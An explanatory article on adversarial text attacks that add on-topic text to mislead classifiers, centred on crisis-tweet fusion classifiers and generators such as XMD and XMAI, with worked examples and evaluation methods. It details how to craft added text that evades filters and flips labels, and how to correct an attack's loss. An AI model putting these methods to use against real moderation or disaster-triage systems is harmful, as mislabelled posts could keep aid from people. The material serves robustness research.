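# Topical coherence in adversarial text attacks on classifiers: how relevance, correspondence and topical drift are measured

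## How added text can mislead a classifier

An adversarial text attack deliberately changes a text so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gives the wrong answer. Some attacks replace words, while others keep every original word and add more. Topical coherence is how well the added text fits the original. Researchers measure it because additions about another subject are easy to filter out, and because a test full of them bears little resemblance to what people really write.

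### Text classifiers and fusion classifiers

A text classifier takes a message, computes a probability for each label on a fixed list, and returns the most probable one. Disaster posts are a common test case because aid organisations need to find the messages they can act on among many thousands. For *CrisisMMD*, Alam, Ofli and Imran (2018) collected tweets with images from seven natural disasters of 2017 and paid crowd workers to label about 16,000 of them. *Differential Attention for Multimodal Crisis Event Analysis* (2025) evaluates a new image-and-text classifier on the same collection.

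An invented post of this kind, written during a flood, reads "Bridge on Route 9 is down" and includes a photo of a broken bridge and a truck. Its correct label is "infrastructure and utility damage", because the labelling instructions that Alam and colleagues gave their workers list collapsed and blocked bridges under that category.

To compute with the text, a classifier first turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) in which texts of similar meaning tend to get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

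cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths, so that only direction counts. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, because the two directions are at right angles.

A fusion classifier computes one representation of the text and another of the image, joins them, and predicts a single label. Ofli, Alam and Imran (2020), in *Analysis of Social Media Data using Multimodal Deep Learning for Disaster Response*, distinguish early fusion, which combines text and image features before any decision, from late fusion, which combines the decisions of separate classifiers by a vote or by training another classifier on them. Verma, Vinay and colleagues (2022) used early fusion in *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal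 Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*, the main study of added text in image-and-text posts. They represented the text with a BERT language model and the image with a VGG-16 network, joined the two representations end to end, and trained a further network on the result.

### Scoring a classifier with F1

The score in most of this work is F1. Precision is the share of posts with a given predicted label that deserve it. Recall is the share of posts deserving the label that receive it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

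F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On crisis posts with no added text, Verma and colleagues report a precision of 0.742, a recall of 0.725 and an F1 of 0.734. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.733. Their figures are probably averages over the labels, since one row of their results has an F1 of 0.733 with a precision of 0.735 and a recall of 0.757, and the harmonic mean of two numbers cannot be lower than both.

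Accuracy, the share of posts labeled correctly, would be misleading here. About 53% of the posts are "not humanitarian", so a classifier that always gave that label would be right more than half the time. Only nine of the 955 test posts are labeled "affected individuals", so missing all nine would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the F1 score for that label would be zero, so the average F1 over the five labels could not exceed 0.8.

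The same study also tested the text and image halves of its classifier separately. On the crisis posts, the text half reached an F1 of 0.713, the image half 0.429, and the two together 0.734. The image adds little to the text, so anyone who can alter the text can alter most of what the prediction depends on.

### Why text needs a standard other than invisibility

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, which comes from work on images. The US standards agency NIST (2025), for example, describes adversarial examples as altered inputs that stay similar to the original but change the prediction.

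In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the classifier's error, then moved every value a tiny step in that direction. The change is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the error, x the image and ε the size of the step. In their best-known example, ε corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and the network changes its label even though a person sees no difference. They attribute this to small changes adding up across many inputs. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of m, steps of size ε can shift the output by εmn, and n is very large for an image.

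Words can't be changed in steps as small as pixel values can, since no word lies halfway between "down" and "open". As a result, according to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), it is unclear how to measure the distance between two texts, and the gradient method that works on pixels does not carry over directly to words. Pixel noise also leaves the content of a photo unchanged, whereas Jia and Liang (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that changing one word can alter what a paragraph means. "Bridge on Route 9 is open" differs from the flood post by a single word, and a classifier would be right to give it a different label.

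Readers can miss some text changes, such as the invisible characters and lookalike letters listed in *Modeling the Attack* (2025). Most changes are noticeable, though, so researchers need a standard other than invisibility. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions: people should give the changed text the same label as before, it should mean the same, and it should read naturally. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still requires much the same, with preserved meaning, fluency and a valid change. These conditions are hard to meet. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a report in which 56.5% of the attacks had changed the meaning of the sentence, so it considers only single-character edits.

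Gilmer and colleagues argue that the standard for an acceptable change should follow from what the attacker needs. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can visibly crop the picture, because viewers will tolerate this as long as the content survives. For added text, the two most important conditions are that the correct label stays the same (label preservation) and that a real user could have written the result (plausibility).

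### Swapping, inserting and appending

Surveys commonly sort text attacks by the size of the unit that changes. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), for instance, separates attacks on characters, words and whole sentences. Whether an attack keeps the original words matters more for topical coherence than the size of the unit.

TextFooler, a word-swapping attack by Jin and colleagues, ranks the words in a text by how much the prediction changes when each one is deleted, then tries to replace the important ones. The candidates for each word are the 50 nearest words by cosine similarity, excluding any that score below 0.7. A replacement must also be the same part of speech and keep the whole sentence similar enough to the original. On short film reviews, the attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six.

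Insertion attacks add words to a text while keeping every original word in its original order. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) use a language model to propose words that suit the context. They changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative, although two of the three added words are complimentary. On short film reviews, insertion reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 32.1%. Their replacement method reduced it only to 44.1% and produced sentences that were less similar to the originals.

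Appending adds text after a passage and leaves the passage itself unchanged. Jia and Liang tested this on question answering by adding a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence shared words with the question but did not contradict the right answer. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. Human F1 dropped by only 3.4 points when the added sentence was picked at random from those that human checkers had approved.

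Added text can mislead a classifier even when it is unrelated to the subject. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, tested systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They added "and true is true" to the second sentence, a phrase they chose because it shares no topical words with the pair and cannot logically change the correct answer. The best system's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2%, where guessing would score 33%. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines. The predicted sentiment should have stayed the same, but it changed in 7.4% to 24.8% of tests, depending on the system.

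### Dilution and three additions to the flood post

A dilution is related text that is added to an input without changing the original words and weakens their effect on the classifier. The term in this sense comes from Verma and colleagues. They count "and true is true" and random web addresses as simple dilutions, which seems inconsistent with their requirement that the added text be related. They mainly study cross-modal dilutions, which add information from a post's image to its text. Their generator, XMD, writes these dilutions automatically.

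Three invented additions to "Bridge on Route 9 is down" mark out the range:

- a random web address, a short string of letters and digits that leads nowhere
- "The home side won the football last night."
- "A truck is stuck at the bridge."

None of the three additions changes the correct label, because the bridge is still down. The web address has no topic, and the football sentence is about something unrelated to both the text and the photo. Only the truck sentence is related text, because it repeats the word "bridge" and describes something in the photo. If it also weakens the effect of the original words, it is a cross-modal dilution.

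The truck might make a reader hesitate between infrastructure damage and vehicle damage, because the original CrisisMMD scheme has a separate label for damaged vehicles, including trucks. Ofli and colleagues merged that label into infrastructure damage when they reduced the scheme to five labels, and Verma and colleagues also use five. Under the merged scheme, the truck is no reason to change the answer.

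An added sentence that describes what the photo shows can still mislead the classifier. The text representation covers the whole text, so a new sentence changes it, while the image representation stays the same. Suppose the classifier gave infrastructure damage a probability of 0.70 before the truck sentence was added, and now gives it 0.40 and "other relevant information" 0.45 (these numbers are also invented). The post now has the wrong label and may never reach the people who repair bridges. Verma and colleagues argue that a fusion classifier should in principle withstand this, since it considers text and image jointly and the photo already shows what the sentence describes.

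In their experiments, adding a random web address lowered F1 on the crisis posts only from 0.734 to 0.705. They had removed web addresses from the posts before training the text half of the classifier, so that half had not been trained on this kind of text.

### The tester and the adversary

A tester or an adversary might add the truck sentence on purpose. The tester wants to estimate robustness, which is how well the classifier performs when inputs vary in ways that should not matter. The adversary wants a wrong label, either a particular one (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). An untargeted attack would be enough for someone who wanted relief crews to overlook the bridge.

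A tester has to make sure that added text doesn't change the correct label. If it does, a new prediction is no longer an error and the tester has measured nothing. Naik and colleagues therefore had people relabel their altered sentence pairs. For pairs with "and true is true" added, the answers matched the original labels 91% of the time. An adversary doesn't have to check labels, but has to worry that a filter or moderator will detect the addition.

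Attackers may also differ in how much they know about the classifier. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and look at the results. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but NIST says the main reason to make it is to test a system against the worst case. Testers do not always need full knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues treated every model as a black box, which let them test paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

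A black-box attack can still require a lot of access to the classifier. TextFooler needs the classifier's confidence scores, and against BERT it used an average of 166 queries for a short film review and 4,403 for a long news article. One of Jia and Liang's methods needs no access, because it appends a suitable sentence without querying the model. Verma and colleagues had more access, since they had trained the classifier themselves and used its output probabilities to train XMD. Their results therefore estimate what a well-informed adversary could achieve.

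Adversaries outside the laboratory may use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The equivalent for the flood post would be to type a sentence about the truck by hand and check whether the post disappears from the damage reports.

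## Why the added text has to stay on the subject

The argument for topical coherence has four premises:

- An adversary's text has to get past any filters and readers that could stop it.
- A tester's text has to be something that users would write. Otherwise a wrong label reveals little about how the classifier will perform in use.
- A tester's text must also leave the correct label unchanged.
- Text about another subject tends to catch the attention of filters and readers, and users seldom write it.

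If these premises hold, adversaries and testers both have reason to stay on the subject. The premise about labels doesn't support that conclusion, and in practice it favors going off the subject.

Verma and colleagues make a similar argument about posts with images. They accept that adding "and true is true" is plausible in some language-only tasks, but argue that it represents little of what people might add to a post with a photo. They also cite evidence that descriptions of an image vary in length, emotion and vocabulary with the writer's personality, age and location. A classifier for social media therefore has to handle a lot of extra wording about the picture.

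Added text is also harder to filter out when it is fitted to each post. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if an attacker's procedure ignores the defender's model, the defender can collect samples of the procedure's output and train on them. A fixed phrase such as "and true is true" is the extreme case, since a one-line rule would remove every instance.

### Why invisibility is the wrong requirement

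Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | They found no convincing case |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, visibly cropped |
| Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that defeats a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
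| Any input that carries a required message or function | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Any input at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises faces |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and found none. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that attackers make only small changes to an input they are given. A common motivating example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, though an attacker could more easily knock the sign over.

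Requiring the attack to be invisible makes even less sense for social media posts, because people can write what they like and readers have no original to compare the finished post with. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. Staying on the subject similarly helps most adversaries, though few strictly need to do it.

An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows the weakness of defending only against small changes. The best defence of the time for handwritten digits was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they left the strokes of each digit alone and changed the background without limit, the digits remained legible but the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image also defeated it, typically within about six attempts. Similarly, a dilution leaves the message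 intact and changes the text around it.

The limit on size at least kept the altered image so close to the original that it deserved the same label, so nobody had to label it again. Added text can change the correct label, so a tester who uses it has to establish the label in some other way.

### Off-topic additions that still work

Naik and colleagues kept the label fixed by adding statements that are always true, because joining such a statement to a sentence does not change what follows from it. Adding a related statement that might be false could have changed the label. For example, "Bridge on Route 9 is down" implies "A bridge is down" but not "A bridge is down and a truck is stuck". For the same reason, they rejected Jia and Liang's distracting sentences as a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

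The phrase probably misleads systems because it is off-topic. Many of them treat shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first. Words with no counterpart in the other sentence reduce the overlap, and the system answers "neutral", meaning the second sentence may or may not be true. In one system, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 34.7% of all errors to 86.3%.

Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar weakness in reading comprehension. When they added an irrelevant sentence to the passage, a BERT model that scored an F1 of 93.2 on the standard test failed 9.8% of the time. Their random web addresses are a further difficulty for the argument that added text has to stay on the subject, because an addition with no topic can look ordinary. All six sample tweets that Ofli and colleagues print contain a shortened web address, and a reader would have to click on a randomly generated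 one to find that it leads nowhere.

These cases show that off-topic text can mislead a classifier without changing the correct label, and can even look normal. How well it works depends on the task. On the crisis posts, Verma and colleagues found that five consecutive random addresses lowered F1 only from 0.734 to 0.693, while XMD's dilutions lowered it to 0.564.

Some systems also don't check the text. If software discards every post labeled "not humanitarian" and nobody looks at the discarded ones, the adversary has no reader to convince. In other cases the readers are on the adversary's side, like the viewers of the boxing match. Followers of a banned group wouldn't mind skipping a line about football if it kept the group's message online. The argument therefore applies to adversaries only when they have to get past a filter or an unsympathetic reader.

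A meaningless phrase is enough to show that a classifier reacts to text it should ignore. But a tester who wants to estimate how often the classifier will fail on real posts needs additions that resemble what users write, and most of those will be about the post's subject.

### On-topic text can change the correct label

The labels for crisis posts sort what people say about a disaster. Added text about the disaster is therefore more likely to change a post's correct label than a sentence about football, which has no bearing on how the post is sorted.

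Suppose "Two people are hurt" is added to the flood post. The instructions that Alam and colleagues gave their workers put posts that report injured people in "injured or dead people", a category that Ofli and colleagues later merged into "affected individuals". The longer post therefore fits both "affected individuals" and "infrastructure and utility damage". Workers had to choose one category, and the instructions for this task had no rule for posts that fit two. A classifier that switches to "affected individuals" gives a defensible answer, but the test counts it as an error. Adding "Volunteers are handing out water at the bridge" causes the same problem, because the post then also fits the label for rescue, volunteering and donations.

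Testers can still add text that bears on the label if they state in advance what should happen to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues call this a directional test, unlike an invariance test, where the prediction should stay the same. They added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and required that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. Google's service failed 34.6% of these tests, meaning that its sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. A comparable test for the flood post would add the sentence about injuries and require that the probability of "affected individuals" not fall.

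Cross-modal dilutions have some built-in protection against adding text that points to a different label. The workers had labeled text and images separately, and Ofli and colleagues kept only pairs whose two labels agreed. Verma and colleagues appear to use the same selection, since their training, validation and test sets are the same sizes as Ofli's. If the photo and the text deserve the same label, a sentence that merely describes the photo should usually point to that label too.

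But XMD does more than describe the photo. It adds an average of 38 words to posts that average 12, so about three quarters of the final text is new. Its training also rewards words that make the classifier favour any label other than the original. Writing about injured people can earn that reward, and the training objective doesn't penalise changing the correct label.

### What a label check would require

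Verma and colleagues report two surveys on whether their diluted posts look real, but none in which people labeled the posts, so the size of their main result is uncertain. XMD reduced accuracy from 82.8% to 71.8%, a net loss of about 105 of the 955 test posts. If the added text had changed the correct label of 5% of the posts, or 48, and the classifier had followed the change each time, 48 of those 105 apparent errors would have been correct answers. The actual number of such answers could be close to zero or well above 48.

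A label check would start with a random mix of original and diluted posts, each with its photo. Several people would label each post following the original instructions, without knowing whether it contained added text or what the classifier had predicted. No one should see both versions of a post, since the first answer would influence the second.

People disagree about how to label even unaltered text, so the original posts serve as a control. When Naik and colleagues had altered pairs relabelled, agreement with the original labels was 91% when "and true is true" appeared once and 85% when it appeared five times. They judged this acceptable because agreement on unaltered pairs is similar. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the 9% or 15% disagreement comes from the added text.

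The check also needs a rule for posts that fit two labels. The simplest is to let people mark every label that applies, and to count a prediction as wrong only if it is not one of the marked labels. The tester could then use these labels to rescore the classifier on both the original and the diluted posts.

With 200 randomly chosen diluted posts, a tester could estimate a 5% rate of changed labels to within about three percentage points. That is a modest amount of work, given that Verma and colleagues already collected five judgements of realism on each of 200 posts. Extra attention should go to the nine posts labeled "affected individuals", which count for a fifth of the average F1, and to the posts whose predicted label changed after the addition.

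### Four properties that can come apart

Researchers sometimes use one measure of quality as if it covered several. Relevance is how closely the added text matches the original text or the image, while fluency is whether it reads as normal, grammatical language. Plausibility and label preservation concern the whole post. Each of these invented additions to "Bridge on Route 9 is down" has one of the properties and lacks the other three:

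| Addition | What it has | Why it lacks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| "bridge truck injured bridge dead truck injured" | Relevance | It is a jumble of words that no user would write, and it introduces casualties. |
| "The photo and sentence above are an exercise from a grammar textbook." | Fluency | It is about grammar, nobody reporting a flood would write it, and it withdraws the report. |
| "lol jk old pic" | Plausibility | It is not a sentence and mentions nothing about the bridge, and it turns the report into a joke ("jk" is short for "just kidding"). |
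| "purple is is seventeen of" | Label preservation | It is meaningless, unrelated to the post and unlike anything a user would write. |

"A truck is stuck at the bridge" has all four. A high similarity score would be evidence only of its relevance. Even a change that preserves meaning can alter the correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

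### Does training on unrealistic examples help?

Developers often retrain a classifier on examples that fooled it. If training on unrealistic examples that are easy to produce also protected against realistic ones, developers would have less need to generate on-topic text.

Naik and colleagues retrained two systems on sentence pairs with the meaningless phrase "and false is not true" added. One system's accuracy on pairs with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but its accuracy was only 49.0% when the phrase was "green is not red". It had learned to ignore particular words, not irrelevant additions in general. The other system's accuracy rose less on the phrase it had trained on, from 39.5% to 49.3%, and fell from 74.2% to 66.6% on unaltered pairs.

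*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of training on text classifiers, malware detectors and detectors of traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words, as in "pKorly executed comedy", and the realistic attack, TextFooler, swapped words for others. For the two detectors, the unrealistic attack changed the numbers that describe a file or a connection without ensuring that a working file or connection could have those numbers.

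The table gives each classifier's accuracy against the realistic attack:

| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious software | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

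Unrealistic examples gave complete protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Using up to four times as many of them did not close the gap for text or malware. Realistic examples took longer to make: 0.7 seconds for a TextFooler example against 0.15 for a misspelled one, and 45 seconds for a realistic malware example against 0.002 for an unrealistic one.

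Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the two kinds of example move an input within the classifier's representation. The average cosine similarity between the two movements was 0.88 or more for botnet traffic and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. Direction explains only part of the differences, since text and botnet traffic had similar values but very different results. In text, the misspelled examples also covered a smaller region than TextFooler's, so they missed part of the area where the classifier was weak.

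Dyrmishi and colleagues' text results depend on treating TextFooler as realistic. Human ratings collected by Morris and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption, because readers often did not agree that TextFooler's changes kept the meaning. Morris and colleagues also found that training on TextFooler's examples made no significant difference to robustness on film reviews. The two studies may disagree because Morris and colleagues added one fixed batch of examples to the training data, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new examples in every round.

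Neither team trained a classifier on added sentences, so their evidence bears only indirectly on dilution. It does suggest that anyone hoping to train on random web addresses instead of on-topic sentences could start with an easy test, adding each to the same posts and comparing the directions in which the text representation moves. If the directions differ as much as they did for malicious software, training on the addresses will probably not help.

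## How a generator keeps added text on the subject

Verma and colleagues' dilution generator, XMD, picks keywords from a post's text and photo. A language model then writes new text that has to contain those keywords, which keeps the new text related to the post. To make it misleading as well, they trained the language model against the classifier they wanted to test.

### From a post to a dilution

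One of Verma and colleagues' examples is a post about a wildfire: "seen from above. entire california communities reduced to ash." XMD extends it in four steps:

1. YAKE, a keyword extractor, picks up to five single words from the text. Here it picks "california", "communities" and "reduced".
2. An object detector lists what is in the photo, and XMD keeps the objects that take up enough of it. Here it keeps "earth" and "rock".
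3. The language model writes text that contains all the keywords, with those from the post's text first.
4. XMD adds the result to the end of the post.

The addition begins "the devastation in california: why have entire communities either been destroyed" and ends with a "bare earth bare rock formation". The classifier correctly labeled the original post as infrastructure damage but labeled the longer one "not humanitarian". The second label is wrong, because the addition repeats the news of destruction.

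YAKE ranks words using statistics from a single text. *POINTER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that YAKE is good at finding common keywords but relatively weak at finding names, which could matter for disaster posts. The posts are also short, so most words occur once and YAKE has little data for ranking them.

For the photo, XMD considers only 150 common kinds of object. It keeps an object as a keyword if the rectangle around it covers at least 10% of the picture. A truck whose rectangle spans 30% of the width and 40% of the height covers 12%, so it qualifies. Because the rule selects by size rather than importance, it would leave out a small figure waiting for rescue on a roof.

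The text and photo of a crisis post together yield about six keywords. The added text averages 38 words, so the language model supplies about five of every six words.

### Writing around the keywords

XMD's language model is POINTER, which Zhang and colleagues first trained on Wikipedia. Many language models write from left to right and may leave out a word they were supposed to use. POINTER starts from the keywords and inserts words around them in stages, keeping every keyword in its original order. At each stage it can put at most one new word in each gap. With the keywords "bridge" and "truck", it might go through these (invented) stages:

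- bridge truck
- bridge blocked truck
- the bridge is blocked by truck
- the bridge is blocked by a truck

The generator stops when it predicts that every gap between words should stay empty. Each stage can roughly double the length, so six keywords could become 38 words in three stages. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator by running the process in reverse, removing the less important words from finished sentences first. It therefore learned to insert nouns and verbs early and words like "the" late.

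POINTER has to use every keyword, including those that don't fit. XMD added a sentence about packing supplies "in my truck near tire" to a post about a group handing out food after Hurricane Irma, presumably because the detector had found a truck and a tire in the photo.

Verma and colleagues' conference slides show what simpler methods would add to the wildfire post:

| Method | Added text |
|---|---|
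| Keywords from the photo | "earth rock" |
| Keywords from the photo and text | "earth rock california communities reduced" |
| Image captioning | "broken rocks lying on the ground" |
| GPT-2, a 2019 language model, continuing the text | "2 days of rain in one day" |
| GPT-2 after training on crisis posts | "it has caused communities to distribute food due to the heavy rains" |

The caption fits the photo but is unrelated to the fire. Both GPT-2 versions use only the text and drift from the fire to rain. Training GPT-2 on crisis posts steered it toward their usual topics but didn't keep it on the subject of this post.

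The words that the language model fills in can also change what a post is about. Another post reads "children unable to attend school in devastated puerto rico", and its correct label is "affected individuals". When Verma and colleagues added only the keywords, including "roof" and "building", the classifier still labeled the post correctly. When XMD turned the same keywords into a sentence ending in "a damaged roof and building", the classifier's answer changed to infrastructure damage. The language model supplied the word "damaged", which makes the new label defensible.

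### Two rounds of training

In the first round, POINTER receives the text keywords of each training post and learns to rebuild the post from them. After five passes through the training posts, it can write text that resembles a crisis tweet. Photo keywords first appear when XMD writes its dilutions, so POINTER has had little practice at working detected objects into a tweet, which may help explain the tire.

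The second round is one more pass with a combined loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

L_combined = L_gen + λ L_adv

L_gen is the loss from the first round and measures how badly the model rebuilds the posts. L_adv is the adversarial loss, which should fall as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. Verma and colleagues used validation posts to choose a weight λ of 0.01. The two losses can differ greatly in size, so the adversarial loss doesn't necessarily have 1% of the influence. A larger λ produces stronger but less relevant dilutions.

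By design, the keywords and L_gen provide relevance and L_adv provides attack strength. To test this, Verma and colleagues compared three versions of XMD on the crisis posts:

| Version | Similarity of the addition to the original text | F1 (0.734 with nothing added) |
|---|---|---|
| Photo keywords, no adversarial training | 0.493 | 0.643 |
| Photo keywords, adversarial training | 0.483 | 0.624 |
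| Photo and text keywords, adversarial training | 0.715 | 0.564 |

The text keywords keep the added text relevant. F1 falls by 0.170 in total. More than half of this fall comes from tweet-like text written around the photo keywords, with no training against the classifier. The text keywords account for 0.060 and adversarial training for only 0.019. Verma and colleagues report no version with both kinds of keyword and no adversarial training, so its contribution to the full system is unknown.

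### A problem in the printed loss

Both the preprint and the published version of the study give the adversarial loss as:

L_adv = −(y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ))

Here ŷ is the total probability that the classifier gives to the wrong labels, and y is 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

When the classifier's answer is right, the formula reduces to −log(1 − ŷ), where 1 − ŷ is the probability of the correct label. Minimising this loss makes the correct label more probable, which is the opposite of the stated aim. When the answer is already wrong, the formula reduces to −log ŷ, and training makes the wrong labels more probable, as intended. Training on the printed loss therefore pushes the generator toward text that strengthens whatever answer the classifier already gives.

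In the flood post example, which uses invented numbers, the truck sentence lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.70 to 0.40 and changed the classifier's prediction.

| | ŷ | Printed loss | −log ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the truck sentence | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| After the truck sentence | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The loss as printed rises when the attack succeeds, so training would steer the generator away from the truck sentence. Using −log ŷ for every post would have the intended effect.

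Verma and colleagues cite two earlier attacks for their way of calculating ŷ, and neither has this problem. *PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) trains a generator to push the classifier towards the opposite of the true label. With only two labels, *PETGEN*'s loss is the same as −log ŷ. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) pushes the classifier towards whichever label the attacker chooses.

The formula is probably a misprint. Adversarial training made the classifier perform slightly worse, and a larger λ made it worse still, whereas the printed loss should, if anything, have protected it. This isn't conclusive because a larger λ also makes the text less coherent, which could by itself make the classifier perform worse.

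Verma and colleagues also don't describe how they pass the classifier's error back to the generator. The usual way doesn't work because choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step. PETGEN and MALCOM get around this with a smooth approximation of the choice. The code Verma and colleagues published includes the training script with the adversarial loss, which should settle both questions.

### Putting the subject into the loss

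Unlike XMD's loss, PETGEN's includes a term that measures whether the text is on the subject. PETGEN writes one more post for a user to attack classifiers that identify fake reviewers or Wikipedia vandals from the user's series of posts. He and colleagues want this post to fit a given subject, such as a particular restaurant, so the loss term measures the distance between the generated posts and their intended subjects. On Yelp reviews, adding this term to the basic generator raised the average topic similarity from 0.382 to 0.559.

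The term compares the generated posts as a group with the subjects as a group, so it would stay the same if two users' posts were swapped and each was now about the wrong restaurant. Other parts of PETGEN therefore have to match each post to its own subject, by giving more weight to the user's past posts on similar subjects. In XMD, keywords tie the added text directly to the post it extends, because they come from that post.

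### The classifiers and the posts

Verma and colleagues trained and attacked one fusion classifier for each of two datasets. The text half of each classifier is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The image half is VGG-16, which was pretrained to recognise objects in photos, so they kept most of it fixed and trained new final layers for each task. A network with three hidden layers joins the halves, using the representation from just before each half's final output.

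| | Crisis posts | Sentiment posts |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Twitter (CrisisMMD) | Reddit |
| Labels | Not humanitarian 53%, other relevant information 22%, rescue, volunteering or donation 14%, infrastructure and utility damage 10%, affected individuals 1% | Happy 34%, gore 25%, creepy 22%, rage 19% |
| Training, validation and test posts | 5,263, 998 and 955 | 2,568, 321 and 318 |

XMD reduced F1 by about the same proportion on both datasets, 23.3% and 22.5%. The Reddit result makes it less likely that most of the drop comes from added text changing the correct label. A sentence about a damaged roof can change which crisis label is correct, but a plain description of a photo is less likely to change whether a post is happy or creepy.

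When Verma and colleagues cut the additions to about 20 words, F1 was still only 0.571, so the effect doesn't seem to come from length alone.

### Inserting single words

Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar (2023), in *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning*, add single words instead of sentences. Their method, XMAI, turns "girl on a chair" into "little girl on a wooden chair". It detects objects in the image along with an attribute of each, such as colour or material, and looks for the same objects in the text. It then puts a blank before each matching noun, and BERT proposes three words to fill it. XMAI gives each candidate a score and inserts the one with the highest:

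S = λ₁p + λ₂s + λ₃d

- p is the probability that BERT gives the word in that position, so it favours fluent text.
- s is the similarity between the word and the detected attribute, so it favours words that fit the image.
- d is the distance between the image and the whole changed text, according to CLIP, a model that gives images and texts comparable embeddings. It favours words that make the text a worse match for the image, and so provides attack strength.

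XMAI rescales each quantity so that its values for the three candidates add up to 1. The default weights are 1 for p and 5 each for s and d. Suppose the detector finds a metal bridge in the flood photo, and BERT proposes three words to go before "bridge" (the numbers are invented):

| Word | p | s | d | S with default weights | S if λ₂ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
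| steel | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| wooden | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

With the default weights, XMAI inserts "steel", which is probably true. Because d favours words that don't fit the photo, putting less weight on s makes XMAI insert "wooden", which is false. XMAI also has no minimum score, so it inserts one of BERT's three suggestions even if all of them are wrong.

Ramshetty and colleagues argue that detecting the wrong object does no harm, because XMAI only uses objects that the text mentions. But this restriction doesn't protect against wrong attributes. They acknowledge that some detected attributes and some of BERT's suggestions reflect stereotypes.

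Unlike XMD, XMAI needs no training. Ramshetty and colleagues tested it on finding the right image for a caption and on judging whether a sentence is true of an image. In the caption test, they attacked the same CLIP model that XMAI uses to calculate d, so the attack had access to its target. XMAI added an average of 1.7 words per caption and lowered the retrieval score, which is higher when the right image ranks nearer the top, from 0.632 to 0.536. When they reversed the sign of d and ignored p and s, the score rose to 0.672. Extra detail therefore helps CLIP when the words suit the image, and XMAI lowers the score by choosing words that CLIP matches poorly to it.

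### When keywords miss the point

Verma and colleagues say that XMD works best when the photo and text have a straightforward relationship. They give two cases where it doesn't:

- In a false rumour about a celebrity, the photo typically yields words such as "man", "smile" and "dress". A sentence built from these would describe the photo accurately but have no connection to the rumour.
- In a hateful meme, the detector may report a clown or a monkey, while the text uses the picture to insult a person or a group. XMD treats the animal as an object in the scene and misses the comparison.

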